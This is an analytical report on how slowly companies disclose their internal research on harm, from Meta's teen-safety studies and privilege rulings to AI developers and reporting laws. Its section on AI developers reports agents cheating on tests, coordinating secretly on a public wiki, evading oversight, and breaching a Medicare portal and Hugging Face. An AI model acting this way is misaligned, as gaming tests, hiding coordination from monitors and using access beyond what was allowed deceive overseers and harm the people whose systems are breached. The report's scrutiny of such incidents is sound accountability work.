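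Meta said the whistleblowers' account consisted of a few examples "stitched together to fit a predetermined and false narrative". Its specific replies, most of which it gave to *The Washington Post*, appear below with the researchers' answers.

| Allegation | Meta's reply | The researchers' answer |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyers rejected studies and edited results | Lawyers give advice but never edit results, and research leaders choose the studies | Both say lawyers did this to their own work |
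| Meta suppressed safety research on VR | It approved almost 180 studies of safety and well-being in VR from 2022 | Sattizahn says the whistleblowers did many of them under restrictions. Savage says Meta did not carry out every study it approved |
| Meta erased data from an interview in Germany about sexual harm to a child under 13 | Privacy law requires deletion of such data if no parent has agreed to its collection | The mother was the person they were interviewing, and she had agreed |
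| Meta approved Project Horton, a study of how to establish users' ages, and then dropped it | It was already developing parental controls and asking users to confirm their birth dates | Meta had released the controls before it approved the study, and children can lie about birth dates |

The researchers are probably too confident that European privacy law didn't apply to the German interview. Their reason is that they had neither questioned the child nor recorded who he was. But the law covers information about anyone who can be identified, even indirectly, and Meta presumably knew who the mother was. Meta could have had a legal reason for caution, though the mother's consent may also have allowed it to keep the notes.

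Meta's count of 180 studies, almost one a week, is reasonable evidence that it didn't stop studying safety in VR. But the count doesn't show whether lawyers shaped the questions and the results, as the two whistleblowers allege. An internal Meta document gives that allegation some support. In it, written after the leak, Meta explained that it now had to weigh its "culture of openness" against the dangers of "conducting and sharing research" on delicate subjects. Meta told the *Post* that the changes were meant to keep research accurate and make sure product teams used it, but the word "conducting" suggests that it also saw danger in doing the research, not only in sharing it. Savage says a lawyer told her the purpose was to "mitigate risk" to the company.

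Neither witness could say how many studies Meta turned down before 2021 and how many afterwards. Sattizahn worked at Meta before and after the leak, so he could at least compare his own experience of the two periods. Savage joined the VR division in January 2022, so she did not see how it treated research before then.

Research on under-age VR users is also where the formula predicts the most deterrence. Counting the children could trigger obligations under COPPA, and the count had low or negative commercial value. Sattizahn wrote that if Meta had removed under-age children, use of its VR products "would plummet".

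### The chat of 7 July 2023

At the Oakland trial, the jury saw how Instagram employees reacted as lawyers edited their slides. The employees, from the well-being team, were preparing the slides for Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, and Max Eulenstein, its head of product. According to MLex, one company lawyer began editing and at least five more joined in. They removed figures showing that teenagers were exposed to harmful content at 1.5 times the adult rate for most categories and 2.5 times for eating disorders. They also changed a statement that teenagers and parents were "worried about social media" to say that they "care deeply" about it.

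One member of the team complained that the lawyer was "tearing apart some of our strongest slides". Francesco Fogu, the director of product design, asked whether the legal department wanted them to share the slides at all. Meagan Palatino replied that, if she had to guess, the lawyers didn't want "a paper trail" leading to executives who might have to testify. She then pasted an in-house lawyer's instruction that slides for Eulenstein or anyone above him should create "no litigation exposure risk". Another colleague, Cristina Foung, wrote that this was "to avoid more facebook files", a reference to *The Wall Street Journal*'s series on Haugen's documents.

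Palatino's first message was openly a guess, and Foung was giving her own interpretation. The copied instruction is much better evidence because it came from a lawyer. It shows that the prospect of litigation changed what employees told executives in writing, which is half of the deterrence argument. It doesn't show that anyone cancelled a study, and the team had the figures because someone at Meta had kept measuring what teenagers saw.

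The two press accounts differ on what the figures cover. Both apply the 2.5 ratio to content about eating disorders, but Engadget's *Adam Mosseri says it's 'news to me'* also applies it to suicide and self-injury, and applies the 1.5 ratio to content that Instagram's rules say it should not recommend to teenagers. Neither account gives the underlying rates, so the ratios can't show how common such content was. A ratio of 2.5 could mean that it made up 5% of teenagers' views and 2% of adults', or 0.05% and 0.02%.

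Mosseri testified that he had never encouraged staff to bring him less information, and that lawyers reviewed such material to give executives the best information possible. Fogu's evidence was more useful to Meta, because he said the team had restored the figures later in the deck and that the meeting led to Teen Accounts. Meta's lawyer also showed the jury a 2023 email to Mosseri and Eulenstein in which the same team proposed a "refreshed vision for teen protection".

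Engadget reported other parts of Fogu's testimony that complicate this account. He said the instruction "surprised" him because he had never before been told to "hide data from leadership". He also said that he was eventually allowed to tell the executives the figures aloud, and that the slides linked to reports containing them. If the figures were on a later slide, the lawyers' edits removed little from the written record. If the executives only heard them, Meta did something close to the oral briefing in the example above, and an overseer who later demanded the slides would have read that parents "care deeply". The final version of the deck would show whether the figures were on a slide.

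Fogu still works for Meta, and he answered "I don't know" so often that Judge Gonzalez Rogers began questioning him herself. But his account of the meeting is plausible, because Mosseri is very unlikely to have approved a large package of protections for teenagers without hearing a reason for it.

### Whether Meta could keep the lawyers' advice secret

Another court had dealt with what looks like the same chat ten months before the Oakland jury saw it. The District of Columbia sued Meta in October 2023, and in 2025 the District's lawyers told Meta that four documents it had handed over seemed to contain legal advice. Meta demanded them back, claiming they were privileged. Judge Yvonne Williams ruled against Meta on 23 October 2025, in the D.C. Superior Court's *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege*.

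Williams described the documents as follows:

- In the first two, researchers passed on advice to remove findings about teenagers' developmental vulnerability, because government investigators could use them.
- In the third, researchers discussed lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on harm to teenagers' mental health because of lawsuits.
- In the fourth, researchers recounted legal advice about a presentation to executives on teenagers' exposure to harmful content.

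The latest of the four documents is from 7 July 2023, so it is very probably the Oakland chat. The District's lawyers had noticed all four by August 2025. If their copy of the chat included the exposure figures, an overseer had the figures within 25 months, a year sooner than the trial suggests.

Williams rejected two of the District's arguments, including that Meta had given up its privilege in October 2021, when its head of global affairs publicly denied that the company hid research it had commissioned. But she accepted that the crime-fraud exception applied, reading it to also cover comparable misconduct. She found probable cause to believe that Meta, while already being sued, had "sought and heeded" advice on how to obscure its liability.

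Probable cause is a low standard. Williams wrote in a footnote that she was not deciding whether Meta had committed misconduct, and Bloomberg Law's *Meta Loses Bid to Block Internal Docs on Teen Mental Health* (2025) noted that she did not address whether Meta had followed the advice. Meta replied that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed", according to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*.

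Three more rulings on the same documents followed in January 2026. Williams refused to reconsider and accused Meta of "sleight of hand" in how it now described the documents (Curley, 2026, *Meta Can't Revisit Order Blocking Clawback Of Attorney Docs*). A week later, the federal judge overseeing discovery in California decided that the crime-fraud exception did not apply (Field, 2026, *No Crime-Fraud Exception For Meta Docs In Discovery Row*). A state judge in Los Angeles agreed with the federal judge three days after that.

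The California judges had Meta employees' sworn statements, which Williams had declined to consider. U.S. Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice's *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026) quotes both rulings. The federal judge found that the versions from before and after the lawyers' advice both still existed, so nobody had destroyed evidence. The Los Angeles judge held that a company may take confidential advice on what to research next, how to describe the results and whether to publish them, as long as it doesn't destroy evidence or conceal it in litigation.

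The Chamber and NetChoice, which represent American businesses and internet companies, asked the District's appeals court to overturn Williams's ruling. They argued that nearly all advice about legal risk "obfuscates" liability in some sense, and that lawyers routinely teach staff to write carefully. As an example, they cited *Ten Steps to Avoid Creating the Internal Document from Hell*, a guide from an association of company lawyers. They are partly right, because a lawyer who stops an employee from presenting a hunch as the company's conclusion makes the record more accurate. But the statistic about eating disorders was not a hunch, and nobody has claimed it was wrong.

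The appeal court turned Meta down on 16 July 2026. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Case Updates* (2026), it held that Williams had made no "clear and indisputable error". That test is hard to meet, so the decision doesn't mean the court agreed with her reasoning.

These rulings affect what a company risks by choosing not to study harm. Under the Los Angeles ruling, plaintiffs can use a company's studies against it before a jury, but they can't show the jury the legal advice that led it to abandon the next study. A company that declines to study a risk on a lawyer's advice can therefore keep its reasons secret, which makes any penalty for that choice hard to enforce. Williams's approach would reduce this imbalance, but it could also lead companies to take legal advice only by phone to avoid creating a written record.

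In Oakland, Gonzalez Rogers avoided the question of fraud by treating the advice in the chat as business advice, which was never privileged. She was already losing patience, and on 20 August she called Meta's in-house lawyer "absolutely wrong" about the legal standard (Atkins, 2026, *Meta Atty 'Absolutely Wrong' On Client Privilege, Judge Warns*). Four days later the states asked her to make Meta recheck all its privilege claims, arguing that it was "actually logically impossible" for the mistake to have affected only one document (Atkins, 2026, *AGs Want Meta's Privilege Claims Reviewed In Bellwether Trial*).

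In September, after the states' case had settled, a federal judge in California ordered Meta to recheck its privilege claims on 300 documents in the remaining litigation. The plaintiffs had complained of a "culture of privilege abuse" and cited Instagram hats embroidered with "a/c priv", lawyers' abbreviation for attorney-client privilege, according to Law360's *Meta Celebrates 'Abuse' Of Atty-Client Privilege, Judge Told*. The hats are weak evidence of abuse because they may have been a joke. The recheck will be better evidence because it should show how many of the 300 claims Meta can still defend.

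### What Meta went on studying

Meta still did large studies of harm after the leak, including its 2023 survey of uncontrolled use in 12 countries. In a 2023 presentation, staff linked such use to teenagers deleting Instagram and called it "a driver of churn", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. They also reported that 56% of the teenagers surveyed found it difficult to manage their time on social media.

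The link with deletion is only a correlation, but a company that is losing teenagers has an obvious reason to find out why. In the example above, if the study were worth $10 million instead of $2 million, the company would run it and write it up even with a 10% chance of exposure. The risk of disclosure should therefore deter research less on harms that drive users away than on harms that don't. Meta fits this pattern, since it kept studying compulsive use on Instagram but allegedly blocked research on young children in VR. That is only one comparison, though, and the two products also differ in staff and applicable law.

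Some employees also kept writing things after Haugen's leak that would look terrible in court. In a 2023 document that MLex describes, written two years after the leak, employees concluded that Instagram's optional tools had been "ineffective" at reducing problematic use. In another, staff reported that only 33% of teenagers knew about Take a Break. A third document, which named Fogu as lead author, included this statement about orders from regulators: "Sometimes we don't comply and accept a fine." He testified that he couldn't remember writing it.

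Meta's publications are harder to interpret. Its *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) presents the company's work with outside academics on the 2020 election as the first partnership of its kind. But the experiments had finished before Haugen left, so their publication is weak evidence of Meta's willingness to start new ones.

In January 2024 Meta announced a pilot programme that would give outside researchers Instagram data for studies of well-being. The non-profit Center for Open Science was to choose the studies. Sattizahn objects that Meta can still refuse requests for data, and that the data leave out the posts people saw. Researchers could therefore learn how long a girl spent on Instagram but not whether she was looking at her friends' posts or at diet advice. He also points out that the announcement came two days before Zuckerberg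 testified to the Senate. In August 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that journalists and academics had used to track how posts spread.

Cuts to research teams are poor evidence that disclosure deters research, because technology companies were cutting costs at the same time. Meta disbanded its Responsible Innovation team, which looked for possible harms in new products, in September 2022, two months before it laid off 11,000 people. Twitter's researchers published a study in October 2021, just after Haugen testified, showing that the platform's ranking amplified right-leaning politicians more than left-leaning ones in six of seven countries. Most of those researchers lost their jobs a year later, when Elon Musk bought the company and dismissed about half its staff. Meta had halted Project Mercury in 2020, before any leak, over what it called a flawed method, according to The Jakarta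 Post's *Meta shut down internal research into mental health effects of Facebook, Instagram* (2025).

The 2026 verdicts could lead companies to study harm more or to study it less. Bloomberg Government's *Social Media Verdicts Spur Online Product Safety Reassessments* (2026) quotes a prediction that companies would respond by "making sure they understand the platform". The Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent, and a company can lose a negligence case over a danger it never studied. But the jury also saw what Meta's researchers had written, so a cautious lawyer could advise a company to do less research. Most of the internal research now public dates from 2023 or earlier, so it can't show how Meta has responded to the verdicts.

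## Whether AI developers are in the same position

Companies that build AI models, including Meta, also study their own products and decide how much of the results to publish. Their internal findings are mostly pre-release test results, data on how users are faring, and incidents in which a model did something its developer hadn't intended. Developers publish many of their test results but much less about their users. They have reported several incidents only after months had passed or after outsiders had found them.

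### Three views of the comparison

Eberly argues that AI companies now face the same legal risk from internal research as Meta. There are strong reasons to expect the same delays in disclosure. An AI developer holds conversation logs and training records that outsiders can't see, it sells the product it is studying, and its lawyers know that two juries have read Meta's internal documents. In *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board*, Nolan (2026) quotes Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, as saying that the transparency laws passed in the US so far wouldn't cover the incidents she describes.

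OpenAI wrote in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, released in September 2026, that it had sought to publish its findings about misalignment, which is behaviour that departs from a model's intended goals, instructions or safety limits. Developers also publish system cards, which report tests of a major new model's capabilities and safety, and they let some outsiders test models before release. According to OpenAI's submission in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, more than 100 outside "red teamers", people who try to make a model misbehave, worked on GPT-4o before its launch. Facebook published no comparable document with new Instagram features, and Mosseri admitted in 2021 that the company didn't regularly send research to regulators.

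A third view is that the comparison with Meta holds for harm to users but not for dangerous capabilities. The outside researchers Eberly cites come closest to this view. They fear that AI companies will study their models' behaviour more closely than their models' effects on people, especially children.

Delays in disclosure are likely to be short for tests of capabilities and long for data about users. Once a model is on sale, anyone with access can test whether it helps people break into computers, so its developer gains little by hiding a bad result. A frightening score also makes the product look powerful. In contrast, nobody outside OpenAI can count how many of its users talk about suicide, and publishing the number would not make its product more attractive.

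### Tests before release

OpenAI's treatment of GPT-6 Astra, a model it began releasing in September 2026, fits that prediction. Nolan reported that OpenAI's evaluations found a "substantial decline" in how much people could learn about possible misbehaviour from Astra's chain of thought, the reasoning steps a model writes out as it works. *Nobody's monitoring caught OpenAI's German wiki breakout* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI also disclosed that Astra sometimes tries to evade oversight. Both results make the product look harder to control, and OpenAI published them around the launch. By contrast, Facebook's slide about body image took 22 months to reach Congress, and an employee had to copy it to get it there.

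OpenAI was also advertising Astra's power. Engadget's *Rogue OpenAI agents took over a German coding forum* reported that the model got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests a model's ability to exploit software flaws. The score is alarming, but customers can also read it as evidence that Astra is very good with code.

The developer still chooses the tests and writes the system card. A larger gap is that system cards come with releases, while developers also use unreleased models internally. Some of these are agents, models that carry out tasks by themselves using tools such as a web browser. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, the agent that broke into an Australian Medicare portal in June 2026 was an internal one without the usual safeguards of public models. An overseer who had read every OpenAI system card that month would probably have learned little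 about that agent.

A company can also release a model before its tests are ready. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), when the company launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it noted in the original system card that it was still working on better benchmarks for mental and emotional distress. Readers of the card could see this gap in testing, so they had more information than Facebook's users did. But OpenAI still released the model to hundreds of millions of people before it was satisfied with how it measured the risk.

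Meta's chatbots don't fit the more flattering picture. According to internal documents filed in the New Mexico case, Zuckerberg approved letting minors use AI companions that safety staff warned were capable of sexual interactions. The documents became public the month before the trial was due, as *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (LexisNexis) reports. This is the state's allegation, and the staff warning may have come from a formal test or only from experience with the product. Either way, the public learned of it through an attorney general's lawsuit, as it did with much of the research on Instagram. The product was new, but the finding again concerned harm to children. That supports the third view, though it is only one case, from the company with the worst record of this kind.

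### What developers know about their users

AI developers most resemble Meta in what they know about their users, though OpenAI has published more than Meta did. On 27 October 2025, OpenAI released *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, which estimated how many users showed signs of serious distress. The last column of the table applies the paper's percentages to about 800 million weekly users, the number OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had given that month.

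| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Users per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |

The groups overlap, so the numbers can't be added together. The suicide figure for messages also includes milder and less explicit signs than the figure for users.

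OpenAI published both the share of users and the share of messages, whereas Meta had published only the share of views for bullying. OpenAI's user figures were three to seven times its message figures, so someone who saw only the message figures would have underestimated how common these problems were among users.

The estimates are uncertain, as OpenAI acknowledged. It compared the task to testing for a rare disease, where even an accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones. Suppose software checks a million users, flags 1,500 of them and catches 80% of those who are planning suicide. If it wrongly flags 0.05% of everyone else, about 500 people, then about 1,250 users are planning suicide. If it wrongly flags 0.1%, the number is half that, about 625.

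These figures also don't show whether ChatGPT made people better or worse. Some people in any group of 800 million are suicidal, and they may turn to a chatbot because they already feel desperate. OpenAI had looked into the question of cause with the MIT Media Lab, in work published in March 2025 that included a four-week randomized trial of nearly 1,000 people. Heavier users tended to be lonelier and more dependent on the chatbot. But the researchers had randomly assigned the type of conversation, not the amount of use, so this result was only a correlation. OpenAI still published it, whereas Facebook stopped Project Mercury and kept the pilot's results private.

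OpenAI was less open about how often ChatGPT answered badly. It reported that unsatisfactory replies about suicide and self-harm had fallen by an estimated 65% in real conversations, but not what they had fallen from. A drop from 10% to 3.5% is a 65% reduction, and so is a drop from 1% to 0.35%. It did give rates for sets of deliberately difficult test conversations:

| Subject of the test conversations | Previous GPT-5: replies meeting OpenAI's standard | New GPT-5: replies meeting OpenAI's standard |
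|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar problems | 27% | 92% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 77% | 91% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% | 97% |

OpenAI's previous model passed 27% of the hardest conversations about psychosis and mania. It would have done better with most users, because ordinary conversations are easier. The public learned of the result 24 days after OpenAI had replaced the model. The result would have been more useful to overseers while people were still using the model. The date OpenAI first had the result is not public.

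Before October 2025, OpenAI already knew something about how its models handled mental health emergencies. *Helping people when they need it most*, which OpenAI published after GPT-5's launch in August 2025, reported that the model gave over 25% fewer "non-ideal" answers in such emergencies than GPT-4o, so OpenAI must have measured both models. By 2 September it had begun sending some conversations with signs of acute distress to models that reason for longer, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). The shares of users it reported in October may have been new, since OpenAI called them an "initial analysis".

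By then ChatGPT had been public for almost three years. The available evidence doesn't show whether OpenAI went most of that time without counting suicidal users, which would mean a long detection delay, or counted them and kept the results private, which would mean a long disclosure delay.

Lawsuits might bring AI developers' internal research to light. OpenAI, Google and the chatbot company Character.AI face consumer safety and wrongful death suits over their chatbots, according to Futurism's *Bells Tolling*. No body of internal research comparable to Meta's is publicly known to have emerged from these suits. That is weak evidence that the companies have nothing to hide, because discovery is slow. Project Mercury became public about two years after the states sued Meta.

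The most direct accusation that OpenAI held back research concerns its work on the economy. Wired reported in late 2025 that the company had become hesitant to publish research on AI's negative effects, and that this had contributed to at least two departures from its economic research team. Wired relied on four unnamed people, according to the extract in beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* gives data on the jobs AI might replace as an example of this research. Tom Cunningham, one of those who left, had warned colleagues that the team was moving towards advocacy.

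OpenAI replied that it had only widened the team's scope and that its economists still published rigorous work. Particle.news' *OpenAI Faces Scrutiny Over Economic Research as Departures Highlight Publishing Limits* relays a memo that Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, sent after Cunningham left. Kwon wrote that the company should build solutions as well as identify problems. Even if he wrote that in good faith, a researcher could reasonably take it as a hint to hold back unfavorable findings. To know whether OpenAI suppressed a result, outsiders would need to see a finished study it had declined to publish, as they eventually saw Facebook's slides.

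OpenAI has since published some economic results that don't help sell its products. In a report of August 2026, it found no correlation between companies' use of AI and their revenue per employee, according to Fortune's *Buried in OpenAI's latest research* (2026). A graph in the report also showed that business use of OpenAI's products barely grew in the last three months of 2025. A general ban on publishing bad news is therefore unlikely. But the accusation was about harm to the economy, such as mass job losses, which is different from disappointing revenue.

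An independent measure supports the view that developers are especially secretive about their models' effects on people. The 2025 *Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores major developers out of 100 for what they disclose. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40, although the researchers had changed some criteria and added companies. Developers were most opaque about training data, computing power, and how people used the models after release and how that use affected them. By publishing its mental health figures, OpenAI has therefore disclosed more about these effects than most developers do.

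### Incidents

Incidents are easier to date than harms that have to be inferred from surveys. The table lists the incidents with usable dates that OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed in 2026.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | When outsiders knew | Total delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI model uploaded a file so that it could cite it in a test | October 2025 | Unknown | 16 September 2026 | About 11 months |
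| OpenAI agents shared files over the public internet | April 2026 | Unknown | 16 September 2026 | About 5 months |
| Anthropic models breached three organizations during tests | From April 2026 | Unknown | 30 July 2026 | Up to 4 months |
| OpenAI agents used a German wiki as a message board | From late May 2026 | By August 2026 | Late August 2026 | About 3 months |
| OpenAI agent opened non-public Medicare files | 18 June 2026 | By 12 August 2026 | 10 September 2026 | 84 days |
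| OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models | 11–13 July 2026 | 20 July 2026 | July 2026 | Under 3 weeks |

The first two rows come from The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) gives Anthropic's dates, and OpenAI described the July attack in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

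The Medicare case is the only one with dates firm enough to separate the two kinds of delay. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, according to documents that an Australian minister released in November. It may have known a little earlier, so the split is:

- Detection delay, 18 June to 12 August: at most 55 days
- Disclosure delay, 12 August to 10 September: at least 29 days

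The 84 days in the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* run from the American date of the breach to the Australian date of the email. In Australian time the breach happened on 19 June, so the total is 83 days.

About two-thirds of this delay passed before OpenAI is known to have noticed the breach. It found the breach only when it reviewed billions of training and evaluation runs after the attack on Hugging Face. Meta's main problem, by contrast, was that its researchers already had findings that overseers lacked. Because OpenAI couldn't report a breach it hadn't found, a rule requiring quick reports would have made less difference to it in this case than to Meta.

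The remaining 29 days still mattered because the agent had found a way to make a government server carry out its instructions without a password. OpenAI knew of this flaw for at least four weeks while Services Australia, the agency that ran the server, did not. The agency took the portal offline five days after the email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that "It took until September 10 before there was any notification at all", according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). OpenAI said it had wanted to finish its investigation and give a detailed account, but conceded that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026).

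The government was slow too. Services Australia opened the email almost 36 hours after it arrived, and nine days passed before the Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about it. Information Age reported that the agency's chief of information security also planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement, which suggests that overseers can also prefer to keep an incident quiet for a while.

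The German wiki case looks more like Meta's. Two outside researchers, Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd, found the wiki in late August by searching the web for signs of unauthorized agents. The agents had made more than 15,000 edits, sharing tips on cheating in tests. OpenAI staff had known for weeks, but the company confirmed the episode only after Reuters reported it on 4 September.

Unnamed OpenAI employees told Reuters that executives had pressed them to keep quiet and that legal advisers were among those who resisted a closer investigation. OpenAI said the claim about its lawyers was false. That claim resembles what Meta's researchers alleged about Meta's lawyers, but the evidence for it is much weaker because no court has obtained the relevant messages.

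According to The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*, OpenAI didn't disclose the wiki on the grounds that it wasn't a security incident and resembled behaviour the company had already reported. Stan argues that this fits a pattern in which OpenAI publishes categories of risk and withholds particular instances. Her point is a good one, because an overseer who knows only that a model sometimes cheats can't ask which website it used, how long the cheating lasted or whether anyone was harmed. Facebook likewise acknowledged in general terms that social media has risks while keeping the slides private.

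After the Hugging Face attack, two members of Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, wrote to OpenAI to ask whether it knew of similar cases. Ryan complained that OpenAI had refused to answer their questions, which would resemble the way Facebook evaded a letter in August 2021. If OpenAI already knew about the wiki when it refused, its response was arguably worse than Facebook's, because the question was about particular events and needed no scientific judgement. The public dates are too vague to show whether it knew by then.

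OpenAI conceded on 5 September that its disclosure practices "need to expand", according to The Business Times' *OpenAI acknowledges agents' misuse of German wiki* (2026). Eleven days later it published its reporting framework with six cases. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* reports that the company aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12, but set no fixed timetable for complex ones. Cases affecting outsiders fall into this last group, according to Tom's Hardware, though OpenAI intends to publish an initial notice as soon as possible. The six cases did not include the Medicare breach, which OpenAI had already reported to Services Australia.

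For the oldest of the six cases, it is hard to tell how much of the delay came before OpenAI noticed the behaviour and how much came after. The behaviour occurred in October 2025, but OpenAI said it had observed all six cases in the previous six months. If that was exact, the company noticed this one in March 2026 at the earliest, at least four months after the event, and then took up to six months to publish. If the wording was loose, OpenAI may have known for most of the 11 months between the event and publication.

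Anthropic took about as long to report its breaches as OpenAI took with the Medicare files, or somewhat longer, so slow reporting isn't limited to one developer. According to The Indian Express, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI also reported incidents months late. Without knowing when Anthropic noticed its three breaches, we can't tell whether it was slow to detect them or to report them.

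All these delays are shorter than the ones in Meta's record, which mostly ran to years. Part of the difference arises because the longest delays haven't ended and can't be counted yet, as with Meta's newest findings. But incidents also leave traces outside the company. Hugging Face reported the attack on its systems before OpenAI had worked out that its own agents were responsible, and anyone could read the wiki. A girl who feels worse after an hour on Instagram leaves no record that a stranger can find. The uploaded files, the cases in the table with no known victim outside OpenAI, took the longest to come out.

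### How much a delay matters when models change quickly

Findings about AI models go out of date quickly because the models change so fast. *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, published by The Decoder, reports that the lead on Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests of models' capabilities, has changed 17 times since February 2024. The median leader has lasted about seven weeks. Dividing a delay in disclosure by seven weeks therefore shows roughly how many models could take and lose the lead before an overseer hears of a problem.

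| Delay | Length in weeks | Number of typical leads |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's disclosure delay over Medicare | 4 | 0.6 |
| The whole Medicare delay | 12 | 1.7 |
| OpenAI's October 2025 case | 48 | 7 |
| Facebook's "one in three" slide | 96 | 14 |

A delay as long as Facebook's would therefore be worse at an AI developer, because many findings about a model would be useless for regulating it by the time a regulator received them. For example, OpenAI replaced the August 2025 version of GPT-5 in ChatGPT after seven weeks, so even a regulator who had received its poor results on psychosis two months after launch would have been reading about a model that ChatGPT no longer used by default.

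The comparison exaggerates the problem in some ways. Epoch's index measures ability, not safety. The lead also usually passes from one company to another, so a model can lose first place and remain in use for a year. The new top model may be only slightly better than the old one and share its faults.

Some findings stay relevant much longer than the model that prompted them. In October 2025 an OpenAI model used an outside website to cheat on a test, and in May 2026 a swarm of agents did much the same on the German wiki. If OpenAI had published the October finding promptly, people like Von Arx and Slade Byrd might have started searching sooner, and owners of neglected websites would have had a reason to check them. Data on users probably stay useful too, because people in distress are likely to go on confiding in chatbots whichever model answers them.

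Litigation is the slowest way to learn about such findings. Project Mercury's slides may have taken 62 months to become public. If a finding about ChatGPT from August 2025 took as long, it would come out in October 2030. A jury could still use it to judge what OpenAI knew in 2025, but a regulator would need newer evidence about the models in use by then.

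## Which rules would bring internal findings out sooner

Meta's findings came out late mainly because US law didn't require the company to report them. Makers of heaters and industrial chemicals do have to report dangers they discover, and large platforms in the European Union must assess the risks their own services create. Under the August settlement, Meta must let in an outside auditor. Regulators can also reward companies for sharing bad news. The US Environmental Protection Agency, for example, waives much of the fine when a company finds and discloses its own violation.

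The table compares these approaches. The product and chemical laws don't cover apps, so they serve here only as models.

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Who receives the information | Internal research covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer Product Safety Act | Information pointing to a seriously hazardous defect | 24 hours, usually after up to 10 working days of investigation | Consumer Product Safety Commission | Yes, if it points to a hazard |
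| Toxic Substances Control Act | Information pointing to a substantial risk to health or the environment | 30 days | EPA | Yes, including early results |
| EU Digital Services Act | The calendar, or the launch of a risky feature | Yearly, and before such a launch | European Commission and a national regulator, then the public | As material for the company's own assessment, or on request |
| 2026 Meta settlement | The auditor's review | None for new research | Auditor and a committee of attorneys general | If the auditor needs it to check a required change |
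| EPA's audit policy | A company's choice to disclose a violation | 21 days after discovery | EPA | Only if it reveals a violation |

### Reporting a defect or a chemical risk

Suppose a heater company's laboratory finds that a plug overheats. The Consumer Product Safety Commission assumes that the chief executive will learn of this within five days. If staff aren't sure the plug is dangerous, they can usually investigate for ten working days, and the company then has 24 hours to report. The company can deny in its report that the plug is defective, and the commission must usually keep the report confidential at first.

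The five-day assumption would have been useful in the Oakland dispute over which figures Mosseri had seen. Under the product rule, what he had seen wouldn't matter, because a company can't postpone its duty to report by keeping an executive uninformed. Executives also risk prison. In 2023 a Los Angeles jury convicted two for failing to report promptly that their company's dehumidifiers could catch fire.

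The chemical law would suit an overseer of internal research better because it covers studies as well as accidents. A company must report information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that a chemical presents a substantial risk, and the EPA expects the report before the risk is proven.

But companies have broken this rule for decades at a time. The EPA alleged that DuPont learned in 1981 that PFOA, a chemical it used to make Teflon, had passed from a pregnant worker to her baby. The agency heard about it some 20 years later, from a lawyer representing people who lived near a DuPont plant. DuPont settled this and related allegations in 2005 for $16.5 million without admitting liability. Despite the reporting duty, the finding came out through a lawsuit, and it took much longer to come out than any of Meta's known findings.

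Many companies, like DuPont, failed to report studies to the EPA. In 1991 the agency offered lower penalties to companies that handed in studies they should already have reported, and it received more than 10,000 studies. A reporting duty therefore needs someone to check that companies comply, and a penalty large enough to matter to them.

For apps, the harder problem is deciding what counts as a reportable harm. A heater that catches fire is clearly dangerous, but it is less clear that Facebook injures people if they feel slightly less anxious after a week without it. Lawmakers could list the outcomes that count, such as self-harm, eating disorders, lost sleep and clinical depression, and require a report when an experiment or a large survey links one of them to the product. They would also have to cover effects on small groups, since a small average effect can hide a larger one in those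 groups.

### Assessing risks every year

The Digital Services Act (DSA) avoids this problem by setting a timetable. Its strictest rules apply to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and have applied to Facebook and Instagram since August 2023. Each year the company must:

1. Assess the "systemic risks" of its service, including harm to children and to people's mental well-being.
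2. Take reasonable steps to reduce those risks.
3. Pay for an independent audit of its compliance.
4. Send the results to regulators, and publish a version within three months of receiving the audit report.

The company must also assess these risks before it launches any feature likely to have a critical effect on them. It has to keep the supporting documents for at least three years and hand them over if regulators ask.

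The DSA requires companies to look for harm as well as report it, which American product and chemical laws mostly don't. A company therefore can't comply by declining to assess its effect on teenagers. Regulators can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking the main rules, and up to 1% for giving them incomplete or misleading information. Facebook's revenue in 2020 was about $86 billion, so an answer to a European regulator as evasive as the one it gave two senators in August 2021 could have cost it up to about $860 million.

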